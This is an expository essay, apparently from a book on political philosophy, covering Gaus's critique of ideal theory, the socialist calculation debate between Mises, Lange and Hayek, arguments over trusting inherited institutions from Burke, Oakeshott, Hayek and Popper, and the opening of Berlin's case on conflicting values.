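A vote on public goods would make the society more like the ideal but less just, because the rich could use their wealth to control the result. If officials set incomes, the society would be more just, but this socialist thinks rule by experts leads away from self-government. Gaus asks how she can be so sure that the ideal scores 100 when nobody can say how the arrangements on the way to it would work. He expects that people would drastically revise their opinion of the ideal if they ever got near it.

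Gaus argues that the Choice becomes almost certain to arise as N and K grow. He cites fieldwork by Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that the rules inside real institutions depend strongly on one another. Their work is good evidence that K is well above 0, but weaker evidence of separate peaks, which also require that the interactions turn good reforms into bad ones. Whether someone faces the Choice also depends on how they measure similarity to the ideal. Gaus grants that someone who saw official control of incomes as a step towards democratic control would not face it, since the same reform would make the society both more just and more like the ideal.

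His doubt about distant societies is plausible, but people can learn something about them by studying other countries. A Greek minister can study how unemployment insurance works in Denmark, although it might work differently alongside Greek institutions.

### Many outlooks, many goals

People who think about society differently see different arrangements as close to the current one, which can help them escape a poor peak. In a model that Page built with Lu Hong, a group gets stuck only at a point that every member regards as a peak. With enough different outlooks, the only such point is the best solution.

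Gaus accepts that other outlooks can help, but he sees two difficulties. A step that seems short to one person may be a long leap for another, who cannot judge where it would lead. And people whose outlooks differ enough to be useful also disagree about the goal, and may hardly understand one another. He imagines an atheist who wants to commit an evangelical Christian to an asylum. These two will never exchange ideas directly, but a Catholic scientist may listen to the evangelical, a broad-minded secular scientist to the Catholic, and the atheist to the secular scientist.

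Gaus therefore recommends what he calls the Open Society, which has no shared ideal and protects different outlooks and the contacts between them. He admits he was surprised to conclude that people who badly want to know what perfect justice is have good reason to live among others who are wrong about it.

Page agrees with most of this but thinks something is missing. How far a society must look depends on how many institutions have to change together before things improve. Twenty institutions form 190 pairs and 4,845 groups of four. A more rugged landscape requires people to evaluate larger changes and makes those changes harder to evaluate. Page sees no guarantee that an Open Society will look far enough to leave a poor peak without chasing a false ideal.

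Gaus does not answer this directly, but his nearest example is a manufacturer who puts most of her research teams on small improvements and a few on radical ones whose prospects nobody can estimate. This is sensible for a firm, but a country can rarely run several constitutions at once, although the regions of a federation may come close.

Page also denies that distance always makes judgement difficult. A television producer who wants to replace Boston as a location might go through the alphabet and come to Boulder, which is far away on the map but no harder to assess. He concedes that a large social change is more like rewriting long stretches of a genome, with effects nobody can foresee. He adds his own reason for distrusting ideals: technology and population growth keep changing the landscape, so the highest peak may later become a valley.

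### Is the Open Society another ideal?

Wiens thinks that Gaus's model clarifies the dispute between Sen and Simmons but leaves out how anyone decides which society is ideal. In the model, every society has a justice score, much as every country has a score on the Human Development Index. Wiens believes that philosophers such as John Rawls instead make assumptions about people and circumstances, compare the societies that fit those assumptions, and pick the best.

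By this standard, Wiens argues, the Open Society is an ideal too. Gaus considers only societies whose members disagree deeply, and he compares them by how well they accommodate that disagreement and still cooperate. He concludes that the best ones have markets, personal rights such as private property and freedom of conscience, and a rule that people may do whatever nobody has prohibited. Wiens replies that this shows at most which peak is highest in one region. Gaus has not compared it with peaks elsewhere, or explained how people would get there from where they are now.

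Gaus answers that on Wiens's account almost any choice of the best available option would count as an ideal theory. Plato and More imagined a society that seemed fully just, and it became a goal; they did not rank all possible societies. Gaus says that to study people who want to build such a society, he needs to measure both how similar societies are and how just they are, while Wiens's model measures only how just they are. Gaus also rejects Wiens's view that the case for diversity hardly depends on the landscape. He says people need other outlooks because those with a single outlook easily get stuck on a rugged landscape.

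The two also differ about what an ideal is for. Wiens thinks Gaus was too quick to say in his book that ideal theorists must always pursue the ideal. A person might want to know what she would give up by taking a local gain, and then take it. In his reply Gaus asks for less, saying only that an ideal which gives real guidance must often lead people to forgo local improvements. (David Estlund defends the study of ideal justice even if it guides nobody.)

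Gaus is probably right that an ideal should be more than the best of the options someone happened to consider, but he does not answer Wiens's practical point. A Swede can judge the Open Society fairly well because she lives in something like it. It is far from anything that someone living under a dictatorship has experienced, so by Gaus's own argument she cannot be confident how it would work in her country or what would happen during the transition.

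## Why did Hayek think no planner could know enough?

Gaus doubted that people can judge societies very different from their own. Hayek went further and argued that a planner cannot know enough even about the society she lives in, because the facts she needs are scattered among millions of people. He developed this argument during the socialist calculation debate, a long dispute among economists about whether a country that abolished private ownership of land, factories and machines could decide sensibly how to use them.

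### Mises and the railway

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He imagined a state that owns all the means of production and gives people coupons for consumer goods. People would still trade the goods they received, and if one cigar regularly fetched five cigarettes, officials would learn something about what people wanted. But the state would own every blast furnace, so nobody would buy or sell them and they would have no price.

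Mises asks how this state would decide whether to build a railway. Suppose engineers are comparing two routes. The one with a tunnel would save 2,000 tonnes of coal a year, but building it would take an extra 5,000 tonnes of steel and 100,000 hours of work. The engineers can supply these figures but cannot say which route is cheaper, because that depends on what else the country could do with the coal, the steel and the workers. A private company would convert everything into money and compare the totals. Mises thought the socialist state could only make vague estimates.

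Many socialists expected to count hours of labour instead. Mises answered with an example of two products, P and Q, that each take ten hours to make. P needs eight hours of work and two units of a raw material, each of which takes an hour to produce. Q needs nine hours of work and one unit. Counting labour hours makes them equal, but P uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce. Mises added that an hour of skilled work is worth more than an hour of simple work, and that only a market can establish how much more.

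He conceded that a socialist state could manage if nothing ever changed, because it could keep doing what the market economy had done. But he thought the move to socialism would itself change incomes, and therefore what people bought, so the old prices would soon be a poor guide.

Mises concluded that socialism is "the abolition of rational economy", but he had not shown this. Officials who know that steel is short and coal plentiful will choose better than officials who choose at random. He did show that they would have trouble comparing the many long, complicated projects in a modern economy.

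### Lange's planning board

Socialist economists proposed several solutions in the 1930s, though some of these economists had apparently not read Mises, according to Dahdah (1987), in *History and Analysis of the Socialist Calculation Debate*. One idea was to calculate the missing prices. The Italian economists Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had shown that an efficient socialist economy would have to satisfy the same equations as a competitive market. But in a passage that Hayek (1948) quotes in *Individualism and Economic Order*, Pareto counts 70,699 equations for just 100 people and 700 goods. Solving them would give 70,000 quantities, one for each person and good, and 699 prices, one for every good except the one in which prices are measured. Pareto thought the only practical way to solve the equations for a country of forty million was to observe the solution the market produced.

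The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way round the calculation in 1936. Workers would choose their jobs and consumers would spend their wages as they liked, but a Central Planning Board would set the prices of machines, materials and other means of production. It would tell managers to produce as cheaply as possible at those prices, and to expand until the cost of making one more unit equalled its price. The board would raise the price of a material that ran short and lower it if stocks piled up. Abba Lerner, who proposed similar rules for managers, agreed with Adam Smith that prices can lead self-interested people to serve the general interest. Lange was grateful to Mises for raising the problem.

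Suppose that at a price of p pounds, mines supply 10p tonnes of copper a day and factories want 120 − 5p. The board first guesses £5. Factories want 95 tonnes and get 50, so it raises the price to £7, which cuts the shortage to 15 tonnes, and then to £8, where supply and demand are both 80. It has found the right price without knowing either formula. Then a mine floods, and supply falls to 7p. The right price is now £10, but while the board keeps the price at £8, factories want 80 tonnes a day and only 56 are available.

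Hayek replied in 1940. He granted that trial and error might work if conditions rarely changed, but he thought they changed daily. Lange had not said clearly how long each price would stay in force. Before the board could change one, managers would have to report a shortage, officials would have to check the reports, and someone would have to notify every firm that used the material or a possible substitute. The board would also have to set one price for a whole class of goods, so a manager could not pay extra to end a sudden local shortage. Ships, buildings and much heavy machinery are made to order, so the board would have to examine each contract.

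Hayek also asked how the board would know that a manager had produced as cheaply as possible. The board would have to work out what he might have done as well as what he did. A manager judged this way would care more about being able to defend his decisions than about making good ones, and would avoid risks because any loss would count as a failure.

The objection about delay is partly a matter of degree, and Hayek called it a question of "practical judgment". Private firms also print catalogues and keep their prices fixed for months. His point about made-to-order goods is harder to answer, because a ship that nobody has built before has no earlier price to correct.

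### What a tin user needs to know

Hayek (1945) concedes at the start of *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that if one person had all the relevant information about resources and preferences, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of logic. Economists had already worked out the answer, which is that the marginal rate of substitution between any two goods or materials must be the same in all their uses.

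Suppose two factories use both tin and aluminium. In the first, one more tonne of tin can replace three tonnes of aluminium without lowering output. In the second, one tonne of aluminium can replace a tonne of tin. These rates, 3 and 1, are the factories' marginal rates of substitution. If the second factory trades a tonne of tin for a tonne of the first's aluminium, both can produce as much as before, with two tonnes of aluminium left over. As more tin moves, each extra tonne replaces less aluminium in the first factory, and the second needs more aluminium to make up for each tonne it gives up. Once the two rates are equal, moving more tin saves no more aluminium.

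To arrange this, a planner would have to know both rates, and they change whenever a machine breaks down or a customer cancels an order. Hayek objects that nobody ever has such information for a whole society. It exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge".

Prices can produce the same result without anyone collecting the rates. If a tonne of tin costs as much as two tonnes of aluminium, the first factory buys tin, because each tonne saves it three tonnes of aluminium. The second sells tin, because it can replace each tonne with one tonne of aluminium. Both keep trading until one more tonne of tin would save each of them two tonnes of aluminium.

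Hayek gives the example of tin becoming scarcer, either because a source of supply has failed or because someone has found a new use for it. A few people know which, and they start to offer more for the tin that remains. A company that cans vegetables then finds that tin costs a fifth more than last month. It needs to know this price, the prices of glass and other substitutes, and its own business, but not why tin has become more expensive, where the extra demand is, or who will use the tin it gives up. If it puts some of its vegetables in glass jars instead, the price of glass rises a little, and a brewer who has never bought tin starts to reuse his bottles. Tens of thousands of people save tin or its substitutes in this way, though hardly any of them know the cause and nobody has ordered them to.

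The canner may still care why the price rose if he is considering replacing his machinery. The price may be the same in the first week whether a mine is on strike or exhausted, but the strike may end in a month, while the exhausted mine will stay closed. He will probably read the trade press or try to buy tin for delivery next year. A price also depends on what people can afford, so the tin may go to an ornament maker with rich customers rather than a cannery that feeds the poor. The condition Hayek cites can hold in a very unequal society as well as in an equal one. A planner can use it to check whether people are wasting resources, but not to decide who should own them.

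### Four ways of not knowing

People who cite Hayek against planning often run together several claims, and a faster computer would not help equally with all of them.

One argument is that there are too many data to process. A foreword to a later edition of Mises's essay repeats a joke by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko, who said that a complete and balanced plan for next year would be ready, with the help of computers, in 30,000 years. This is the objection that a faster computer could overcome. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek said that once someone had all the facts, it should be easy to put them into formulas with the help of modern computers, and that the real difficulty was getting the facts.

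Hayek also argued that much of the relevant knowledge is local or tacit. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Official statistics leave out facts such as which ships have room, because they lump together things that differ in place and quality. The shipper could report an empty hold to a planning ministry if it asked him in time and he had a reason to answer honestly. He would find it harder to report how he knows which captains are reliable, because this knowledge is tacit, meaning that he can use it but cannot state it fully in words or figures. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), the English version of a 1968 lecture, Hayek said that each person has a unique combination of skills, many of which he could not describe to a government agency, and that he finds out how to use them only when he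 learns from the market what people want. A faster computer cannot process facts that nobody has entered, though better instruments and records might capture many local facts and some skills.

Knowledge can also go out of date before it reaches the centre. Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because things change, and that firms keep going because somebody steps in at once when a supplier fails to deliver. A faster computer would shorten only part of the delay. It could cut the time between a report and a new price from a week to a second, but the board would still have to wait for the manager to notice the problem and for an inspector to check his report.

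Finally, Hayek argues that some knowledge exists only because people compete. He points out that nobody would hold a race or an examination if they knew the result beforehand. People likewise have to find out the cheapest way to make a ball bearing. Suppose an engineer thinks she can make ball bearings for a fifth less than anyone else. In a market she can borrow money, undercut the other producers, and either win their customers or go bankrupt. Lange's board, however, sets the price, so she cannot undercut anyone and has to convince officials that her method is cheaper before she has had a chance to prove it.

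Faster computers would not refute this claim, because the result of the engineer's attempt is not yet in the data. The board could pay for many rival workshops and see what they discovered, but then it would be using competition, and it would still have to decide which engineers to support. Banks have to decide this too, but an engineer whom one bank turns down can try another.

Hayek admits that nobody can measure how well competition discovers facts. To know how much it had missed, an observer would already need to know the facts it was supposed to discover. People can only compare societies that rely on competition with those that do not, and he thought history showed that the first had clearly done better. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, accepts that competition produces new products and methods but adds that their consequences are just as unpredictable,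 so they may harm the common good. He therefore questions the use of Hayek's argument to reject all redistribution and environmental policy. An engineer may, for example, discover a cheaper process that poisons a river, and nobody could learn of the harm from the product's low price.

### From markets to societies

Hayek thought the price system was one example of a spontaneous order. Language is another, and most people who follow the rules of English grammar could not state them. He liked to quote the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, who wrote that nations stumble upon institutions that result from human action but not from human design.

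Hayek contrasted this with a view he traced to the followers of Descartes, that all order in society is the work of somebody's reason. He came to call this view constructivism and attacked it in a 1970 lecture, "The Errors of Constructivism", now in the collection *The Market and Other Orders*. A constructivist believes that because people made their institutions, they can remake them to suit their purposes. Hayek replied that although people's actions produced these institutions, nobody ever had the knowledge needed to design them.

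He also thought constructivists misunderstood what a market is for. In a household or a firm, someone ranks the aims and uses the available means to serve them in that order. A market has no such ranking, so people with very different aims can trade in it. Hayek agreed with critics that markets can satisfy trivial wants before urgent ones. But to prevent this, he argued, somebody would have to impose a single ranking of aims on everyone, and the society could then use only the knowledge of the people in charge. In his view, the members of a large society can share only one aim, an abstract order that improves the chances of any person picked at random.

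Spontaneous orders are not necessarily good, since traffic jams and arms races also arise without anyone designing them. Hayek denied believing that the best system had grown up by some miracle. He said only that people had stumbled on the price system, were still far from making the best use of it, and had not yet designed an alternative that left individuals as free to use their own knowledge. Whether rules deserve trust because they have lasted is a separate question.

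In *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek turns to what social scientists can predict. He borrows a distinction from the American mathematician Warren Weaver. In some systems, such as a gas, a scientist can replace facts about each part with averages. In a system of "organized complexity", such as a society, averages are not enough because the result depends on how the particular parts are connected. Hayek compares predicting such a system to predicting a ball game between evenly matched teams. Someone who knew the attention, muscles and heartbeat of every player at each moment could probably predict the score. A spectator lacks these facts, but if he knows the rules of various games, he can soon tell which one he is watching and what kinds of moves to expect. Hayek calls this a pattern prediction. Likewise, an economist can predict that a low legal limit on rents will lead to a shortage of flats,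 but not who will be unable to find one.

Hayek's argument is about knowledge that people already have but no observer can collect, whereas Popper's argument against forecasting was about future knowledge. Hayek's would therefore apply even in a society that made no more scientific discoveries.

Hayek concluded that people who want to improve society should act like gardeners, who provide the right conditions for growth, rather than craftsmen, who shape each piece. But many reforms require predicting only general patterns, which Hayek thought possible. A minister who sets up unemployment insurance has to predict that builders will lay men off in winter, but not which men.

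Hayek's own main example also shows that economists can disagree about patterns. He thought unemployment resulted mainly from wages and prices that did not match demand. He admitted that he could not say what the right wages were, and that the rival theory, which blamed too little total spending, had more statistical support, but he still called that theory false. Perhaps he was right that economists overrate what they can measure, but a planner could defend her own theory in the same way.

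### Computers, large firms and what prices leave out

Almost thirty years after his first proposal, Lange wrote a short essay called "The Computer and the Market". He said that if he were rewriting his earlier essay, he would answer Hayek with "so what's the trouble?", because an electronic computer would solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as an old computing device that solved them by trial and error, often badly. Its search for the right prices causes booms and slumps, and every price change along the way makes some people richer and others poorer. A computer can work through the wrong prices before anyone acts on them.

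This answers the claim about processing, the only one Lange attributed to Hayek. Lange says little about where the data would come from. He was also more cautious than his question suggests. He thought some economic processes were too complex for any computer, and that the market would still have to confirm the computer's forecasts of what consumers would buy.

Lange is more persuasive about investment. Today's prices reflect today's conditions, but a large investment changes those conditions. For example, he says that people began to want television sets because there was a television industry, not the other way round. He therefore wanted planners to choose a goal, such as the fastest growth of national income, and have a computer work out "shadow prices". A shadow price shows how much more of the goal the country could achieve with one more unit of a resource. Hayek had said in 1945 that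 even a single mind with all the facts would need such numbers. The two men disagreed about whether a planner could find the right ones. Shadow prices for 1980 depend on what the planner assumes in 1965 about technology and tastes in 1980. Private investors have to guess too, but they make many different guesses and lose their own money if they are wrong.

Another reply is that planning already works on a large scale inside firms. A car company decides which of its plants will get the engines without holding an auction. Mises had pointed out in 1920 that each branch of a large firm can keep separate accounts because it uses prices for coal, steel and labour that come from markets outside the firm. A state that owned everything would have no outside markets. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to run a whole country like a firm. But the example of firms does show that planning for hundreds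 of thousands of people is possible where there are markets around them, so Hayek's argument gives a government no reason to think that a national railway or health service is too big to plan.

Other economists have argued that prices carry less information than Hayek thought. Cottrell and Cockshott (2007), in *Against Hayek*, discuss the information lost when people reduce everything about a product to one number. In mainstream economics, Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made a related argument in 1980. If prices revealed everything traders knew, nobody would pay for information, since they could get it free from the price. Prices can therefore never be fully informative in a market where information costs money. Stiglitz also studied cases where a price affects the quality of what is traded. When a bank raises its interest rate, careful borrowers may leave and reckless ones stay, so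 the bank may prefer to keep the rate low and refuse some applicants. A firm that cannot borrow even at a higher rate then learns little from the rate about how scarce credit is.

These are reasons for regulation, public information or insurance in particular markets, but they do little to support central planning. The bank cannot tell which borrowers are reckless, and neither could a ministry that took it over.

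### Does a just society require the same knowledge?

Hayek accepted some kinds of design. In the 1940s he recommended a plan for a new international currency, worked out by two American economists, which he called "very simple and eminently practical". Governments would issue money only in exchange for a fixed bundle of stored raw materials, including wheat, sugar, copper and rubber, and would give the same bundle back on demand. One version had twenty-four commodities. The plan fixed the price of the whole bundle but let the price of each material move freely. Hayek could support it without contradicting himself because the people running the scheme would not need to know why anyone wanted a particular material.

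He also accepted that parliaments should improve the law of property and contract, and in later works he supported a guaranteed minimum income for people who could not earn enough in the market. To provide that minimum, a government needs to know little more than people's incomes. A government that wants to pay each person what he deserves would need to know how hard everyone works and how useful the work is, and it would have to overrule the wages from which people learn where they are needed.

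So Hayek distinguishes designs by how many particular facts they require. Fourier's hourly work schedules fail that test badly, while most constitutional ideals do much better. People can set up independent courts, freedom of religion and equal votes without knowing what anyone will do with them. Their designers must still predict how people in general will behave, and they can get that wrong, for instance by choosing a voting system that produces a deadlocked parliament. But this is a pattern prediction, which Hayek thought possible.

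Hayek was less suspicious of general principles than Popper's advice might suggest. In a 1945 lecture, he criticized politicians who decide each question on its merits, and argued that without principles they would drift towards a society run by commands. He later called on liberals to offer a utopia of their own.

The argument about knowledge has even less to do with purely moral ideals. People could see that slavery was wrong without knowing the price of cotton, although abolitionists did need some idea of how freed people would earn a living. Mises says that prices do not settle such matters, and gives the example of a waterworks that would spoil a waterfall. The accounts can include the loss of tourists but not the loss of beauty, so people have to decide for themselves how much the beauty is worth. He adds that a socialist state would face the same choice.

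## Should inherited institutions be trusted over designed ones?

Imagine a valley where twelve families each farm a narrow strip in every one of twelve fields and spend hours walking between them. To save that time, a reformer gives each family one whole field instead, and harvests rise. But about once in twenty years, a hailstorm destroys the crop in one of the fields. Under the old arrangement, every family lost a twelfth of its harvest when this happened, whereas now one family loses everything. The scattered strips had insured the families against such a loss, although the farmers may have kept them only because their parents did.

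Popper's advice to try a reform and look at the results would not help much here. If the chance of hail is one in twenty each year, there is a 60 per cent chance that the first ten years pass without any, in which case the reform will look like a complete success. Some critics of utopian design conclude that people should trust long-lived institutions even when nobody can say what they are for.

### Burke and the experience of generations

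Burke made the best-known case for trusting inherited institutions in *Reflections on the Revolution in France*. He thought each person's "private stock of reason" was small, and that people did better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". A law that has lasted for generations has been applied in situations no single legislator could have imagined, and people have adjusted it when it failed them. Burke added that the effects of a political change can take a long time to appear, and that a state's prosperity may depend on obscure things that seem unimportant at first. A legislator who abolishes everything he sees no reason for will therefore probably remove something important.

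The French revolutionaries started from the rights of man, which they thought were the same everywhere. Burke replied that people's liberties, and the restraints on them, vary with times and circumstances, so no abstract rule can settle them. He also denied that the living may do as they like with the state, because he saw society as a partnership that includes the dead and the unborn, unlike a trading partnership that merchants can end when it suits them.

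Burke thought that a state with no means of changing could not preserve itself, and he approved of both the English Revolution of 1688 and the American Revolution.

His argument assumes that institutions incorporate people's experience. This is plausible for a rule that judges apply to new cases every year, or for a farming custom whose failure leaves people hungry. It is less plausible for the tax privileges of the French nobility, which lasted for centuries largely because nobles wanted to keep them.

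### Oakeshott's cookery book

In the essay *Rationalism in Politics*, Oakeshott (1947) argued that reformers overlook practical knowledge. He thought every skilled activity involves both technical knowledge, which people can write down as rules, and practical knowledge, which exists only in use and which a learner picks up by working alongside someone who has it. Practical knowledge is close to what Hayek meant by tacit knowledge. A cook can read that a sauce should be heated until it thickens, but still has to recognise when it is thick enough and know what to do if it curdles.

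Oakeshott's "Rationalist" believes that only technical knowledge counts as knowledge. He likes it because it seems certain and complete, like the rules of a game that anyone can learn from scratch. Oakeshott answers that nobody learns anything from scratch. A person who knows one game quickly learns another, but someone who had never come across a rule would be a hopeless pupil. In politics, the Rationalist treats government as a series of problems and expects each to have one best solution that is right everywhere.

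A country can easily copy another's written constitution, but not the habit of leaving office after losing an election. Popper likewise pointed out that a parliamentary opposition is supposed to stop the government from stealing taxpayers' money, but that in some countries it has become a way of sharing out the spoils.

Oakeshott criticizes more than utopian design. He says a Rationalist may have no picture of an ideal society and still be a perfectionist about every detail. His list of Rationalist projects includes Robert Owen's plan for a world convention to free humanity from ignorance and misery. But it also includes "Votes for Women", the revival of Gaelic in Ireland, and the Beveridge Report, which proposed a national system of social insurance for Britain. Popper's piecemeal engineering would probably be on the list as well.

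This list shows a weakness in the argument, because Oakeshott doesn't explain what practical knowledge women's votes would destroy. The women who campaigned for the vote knew from daily life how the law treated them, and most of the men who made the law did not, so practical knowledge can support reform. Practical knowledge can also be wrong. Surgeons once learned from their masters to operate with unwashed hands, and it took experiments and germ theory to stop them.

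The Hungarian-born philosopher Aurel Kolnai (1900–1973) also traced the trouble to the wish for perfection. *The Utopian Mind*, published after his death, argues that utopians want a world with no gap between what is and what ought to be, whereas ordinary moral life consists largely of living with that gap. A reader could accept this argument without thinking that tradition is especially wise.

Oakeshott criticised Hayek as well. According to an essay from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), an American free-market organisation, he said that *The Road to Serfdom* mattered less for how convincing its doctrine was than for being a doctrine at all. A plan to resist all planning might be better than its opposite, he said, but "it belongs to the same style of politics". The National Interest's *A Skeptical Conservative* makes the same complaint about Margaret Thatcher's systematic campaign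 to convert the Conservative Party to free markets.

The remark shows that two people can reject blueprints and still disagree about whether politics needs general principles. Hayek objected to plans that require facts nobody can collect, and free trade does not require them. Oakeshott distrusted any attempt to govern by a theory. But the welfare state that followed the Beveridge Report is now about eighty years old, and people have grown up with it and learned how to run it. A follower of Oakeshott would therefore have some reason today to defend what Oakeshott regarded as a Rationalist project.

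### Hayek on how rules spread

Hayek had a theory of why old rules might deserve respect. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), he says that human instincts developed in small bands whose members knew one another and shared aims. Large societies need other rules, such as respecting strangers' property and keeping contracts with people one will never meet again. Many people dislike these rules because they often forbid what people instinctively want to do. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2021), he says the rules developed among people who had little idea what would happen if everyone followed them.

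He thought they spread because some groups happen to adopt a rule that makes it easier to trade and specialise. These groups become richer and can feed more people, so they grow, and other groups join them or die out. Nobody has to understand why the rule works. Hayek thought religious beliefs had often kept people faithful to a rule long enough to benefit from it. The families in the valley might believe that the village saint wants everyone to have a share of every field. Even if they are wrong about the saint, their village will keep more of its families after a hailstorm than one where each family farms a single field.

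Hayek claimed only that cultural evolution should give established rules the benefit of the doubt, not that the surviving rules must be good. Reason's *The Moral Glue* reports him saying that cockroaches had also survived and that this gave them no moral value. The blog Darwinian Conservatism (2013) quotes his remark that "Evolution cannot be just" and his admission that rules which fed more people may have done little for their happiness. Hayek also argued that only market rules allowed the world to support its present population, so discarding them would condemn much of mankind to poverty and death.

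*The Evolution of the Market*, a critical essay on the book, agrees that markets grew without a designer but doubts that they did so by making groups larger. A rule can spread because following it benefits each person, whatever its effect on the group. Suppose a village lives by farming and fishing for its own needs. A few families start selling fish to outsiders and do well, so others copy them until the village has caught all the fish. Trade has spread, but the village may now feed fewer people. The essay compares such rules to deadly viruses, which also spread well through human populations.

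Many biologists have also been sceptical about selection between groups, because individuals who avoid sacrifices for their group tend to do better than those who make them. This may be less of a problem for customs than for genes, since people imitate their neighbours and punish rule-breakers. Perote-Peña (2025), in *F. A. Hayek's Thinking in the Light of Evolutionary Science*, thinks recent evidence makes Hayek's theory look "almost prophetic". *Is market liberalism adaptive?* argues instead that market morality is too weak to hold groups together, and that Hayek underestimated tribal loyalties.

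Explaining why a rule lasted does not by itself justify keeping it, so the dispute matters less to the case for tradition than it may seem. Carl Menger, who founded the Austrian school of economics to which Hayek belonged, explained how money could arise without anyone planning it. But Econlib's *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* notes that he did not assume undesigned institutions were better than designed ones.

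### When is survival evidence of value?

Suppose someone knows only that a rule is two hundred years old, and would otherwise think it as likely to be harmful as useful. If four in five useful rules last that long but only one in five harmful ones do, the rule's age raises the chance that it is useful from 50 to 80 per cent. Age is evidence of usefulness only if harmful rules tend to disappear sooner than useful ones. Whether they do depends on three conditions.

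A custom's survival can show that it is better than an alternative only if some people have tried the alternative. If every valley has always had scattered strips, the survival of that custom does not show that it is better than whole fields.

Trusting inherited institutions because they have survived also assumes that selection favours those that benefit the people living under them. Hail ruins families who depend on one field, so customs that protect people from hunger tend to survive. But a rule that enriches a king may last because he enforces it, and then its survival is evidence only that it suits kings.

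Finally, the environment has to be reasonably stable. Once families can buy insurance against hail, scattered strips may bring them nothing but extra walking.

The legal subjection of wives in England lasted for centuries but fails all three conditions. Under the common law, a wife's wages and movable goods belonged to her husband, and she generally could not make a contract in her own name. Parliament gave married women control of their earnings in 1870 and of their property more generally in 1882. John Stuart Mill argued in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that the case for subordinating women rested on theory alone, since nobody had ever tried anything else. Selection did not favour the right thing either, because only men sat in Parliament or on the bench, so the law could do wives great harm without giving anyone in power a reason to change it. The law also made less sense for a woman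 who earned her own wage in a cotton mill than for a family that farmed together.

Hayek's theory would not have exposed the injustice, because England grew rich and populous while the law was in force. But England also had juries, patents and a navy, and its success does not show which institutions helped. Popper objected that planners who change everything at once cannot tell which change caused a result, and someone who argues from the success of a whole group has the same problem.

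Asking whether anyone had designed the law would not have helped either, since judges had developed much of it case by case. Hayek admired law that grew in this way, but in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* he admitted that legislatures sometimes needed to correct it, for example where judges had come from a class whose interests shaped their decisions.

### Why Hayek refused to be called a conservative

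Hayek distinguished his position from a simple defense of the past in *Why I Am Not a Conservative*, the postscript to *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). His decisive objection to conservatism was that it offers no alternative direction, so conservatives can slow a change they dislike but still end up going where others choose.

Hayek also thought conservatives feared change and were too fond of authority. He agreed there was a strong case for changing institutions slowly, but he thought conservatives used the government's power to prevent change and cared more about who held that power than about how to limit it. In his view, they might have strong moral convictions, but they lacked political principles that would let them live peacefully with people whose morals differed. He especially disliked their habit of rejecting well-supported scientific theories, such as evolution, because of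 what seemed to follow from them.

Hayek called himself an "Old Whig", after the English party that tried to limit arbitrary power, and he counted Burke as another. He valued old American institutions mainly because they protected liberty. He wrote that follies and abuses "are no better for having long been established principles of policy", and he called for "a thorough sweeping-away of the obstacles to free growth". This is hard to reconcile with giving established rules the benefit of the doubt, because tariffs and monopolies can also be centuries old. Hayek could reply that governments imposed these, whereas honesty and contract developed without government. But he would then be judging institutions by their origin and their effect on freedom, and much less by their age.

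### A presumption or a veto?

Popper dealt with the same problem in a 1948 lecture, *Towards a Rational Theory of Tradition*. He thought Oakeshott's attack on rationalism was powerful and that rationalists had not yet answered it adequately. He considered Burke the best defender of tradition but, according to Critical Rationalism's *Notes on Karl Popper's "Towards a Rational Theory of Tradition"* (2010), faulted him for ending up an irrationalist.

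Popper himself thought that people follow many traditions without noticing, such as wearing a watch on the left wrist. Once they notice one, they can ask whether to keep it, and even if they keep it, it is no longer a taboo. He thought criticism was itself a tradition, which began when Greek philosophers told stories about the causes of storms and invited their listeners to think of better ones. He also had a new objection to rebuilding society from scratch. Reformers get their idea of a better world from the poetry, myths and values of the society they live in, so destroying all its traditions would destroy that idea too.

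He valued traditions partly because they let people predict what others will do. A tradition can do this without containing any hidden wisdom. It matters little which side of the road people drive on, as long as everyone knows which it is. But this reason applies just as well to a rule that a ministry invented ten years ago, and it supports preparing people for a change more than avoiding one. Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right on a single day in 1967, after years of preparation.

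Popper was a little unfair to say that Burke and Oakeshott simply accepted tradition as given. Burke had backed the American colonists, and Oakeshott thought well of people who repaired old institutions. The real disagreement is about how much an institution's age should count. It could be a veto, so that nobody may abolish what has lasted, or only a presumption, so that reformers have to give reasons for a change and defenders need not prove that the institution works.

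Hayek wrote that people may use reason to examine, criticise and reject traditional institutions and moral principles, provided they do so cautiously and piecemeal. This is a presumption in favour of inherited institutions, and it is close to Popper's position. Critics have nonetheless sometimes read Hayek as giving those institutions something close to a veto over reform. *The Current Evidence for Hayek's Cultural Group Selection Theory* (2010) mentions one critic who called his theory "fatalistic" because it left people with little to do but "wait and see".

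A reformer can meet it in two ways. She can find out what the institution does and arrange for something else to do it. In the valley, each family could have its own field and pay a small part of every harvest into a common fund for hail damage. Or she can show that the institution's age is poor evidence of its value, as Mill did for the subjection of women.

The presumption in favor of inherited institutions should also be stronger when a mistake would be harder to undo. The English philosopher Roger Scruton (1944–2020), a modern follower of Burke, stressed that good things are easy to destroy and difficult to create. This is a good reason to be careful about changing an honest civil service, which might take generations to rebuild, but a much weaker reason to keep a tariff that parliament could restore next year. But the people harmed by a bad rule have to live under it while reformers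 collect evidence. When those people object to the rule and had no part in making it, reformers should need to prove much less.

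## Do conflicts between values rule out an ideal society?

Popper, Hayek and Burke all argued that reformers know too little to design a good society. Berlin objected that the things people rightly value conflict with one another, which would be a problem even for a designer who knew everything.

### Berlin's three assumptions

Berlin set out the argument in "The Pursuit of the Ideal", a 1988 lecture published in The New York Review of Books. As a student, he had noticed that philosophers who disagreed about almost everything shared three assumptions. They thought that every genuine question has one true answer, that people can in principle find it, and that the true answers fit together into a single whole. Some looked for the answers in religion and others in science. Hegel and Marx thought that truths changed over the course of history, but they still expected history to end in harmony.

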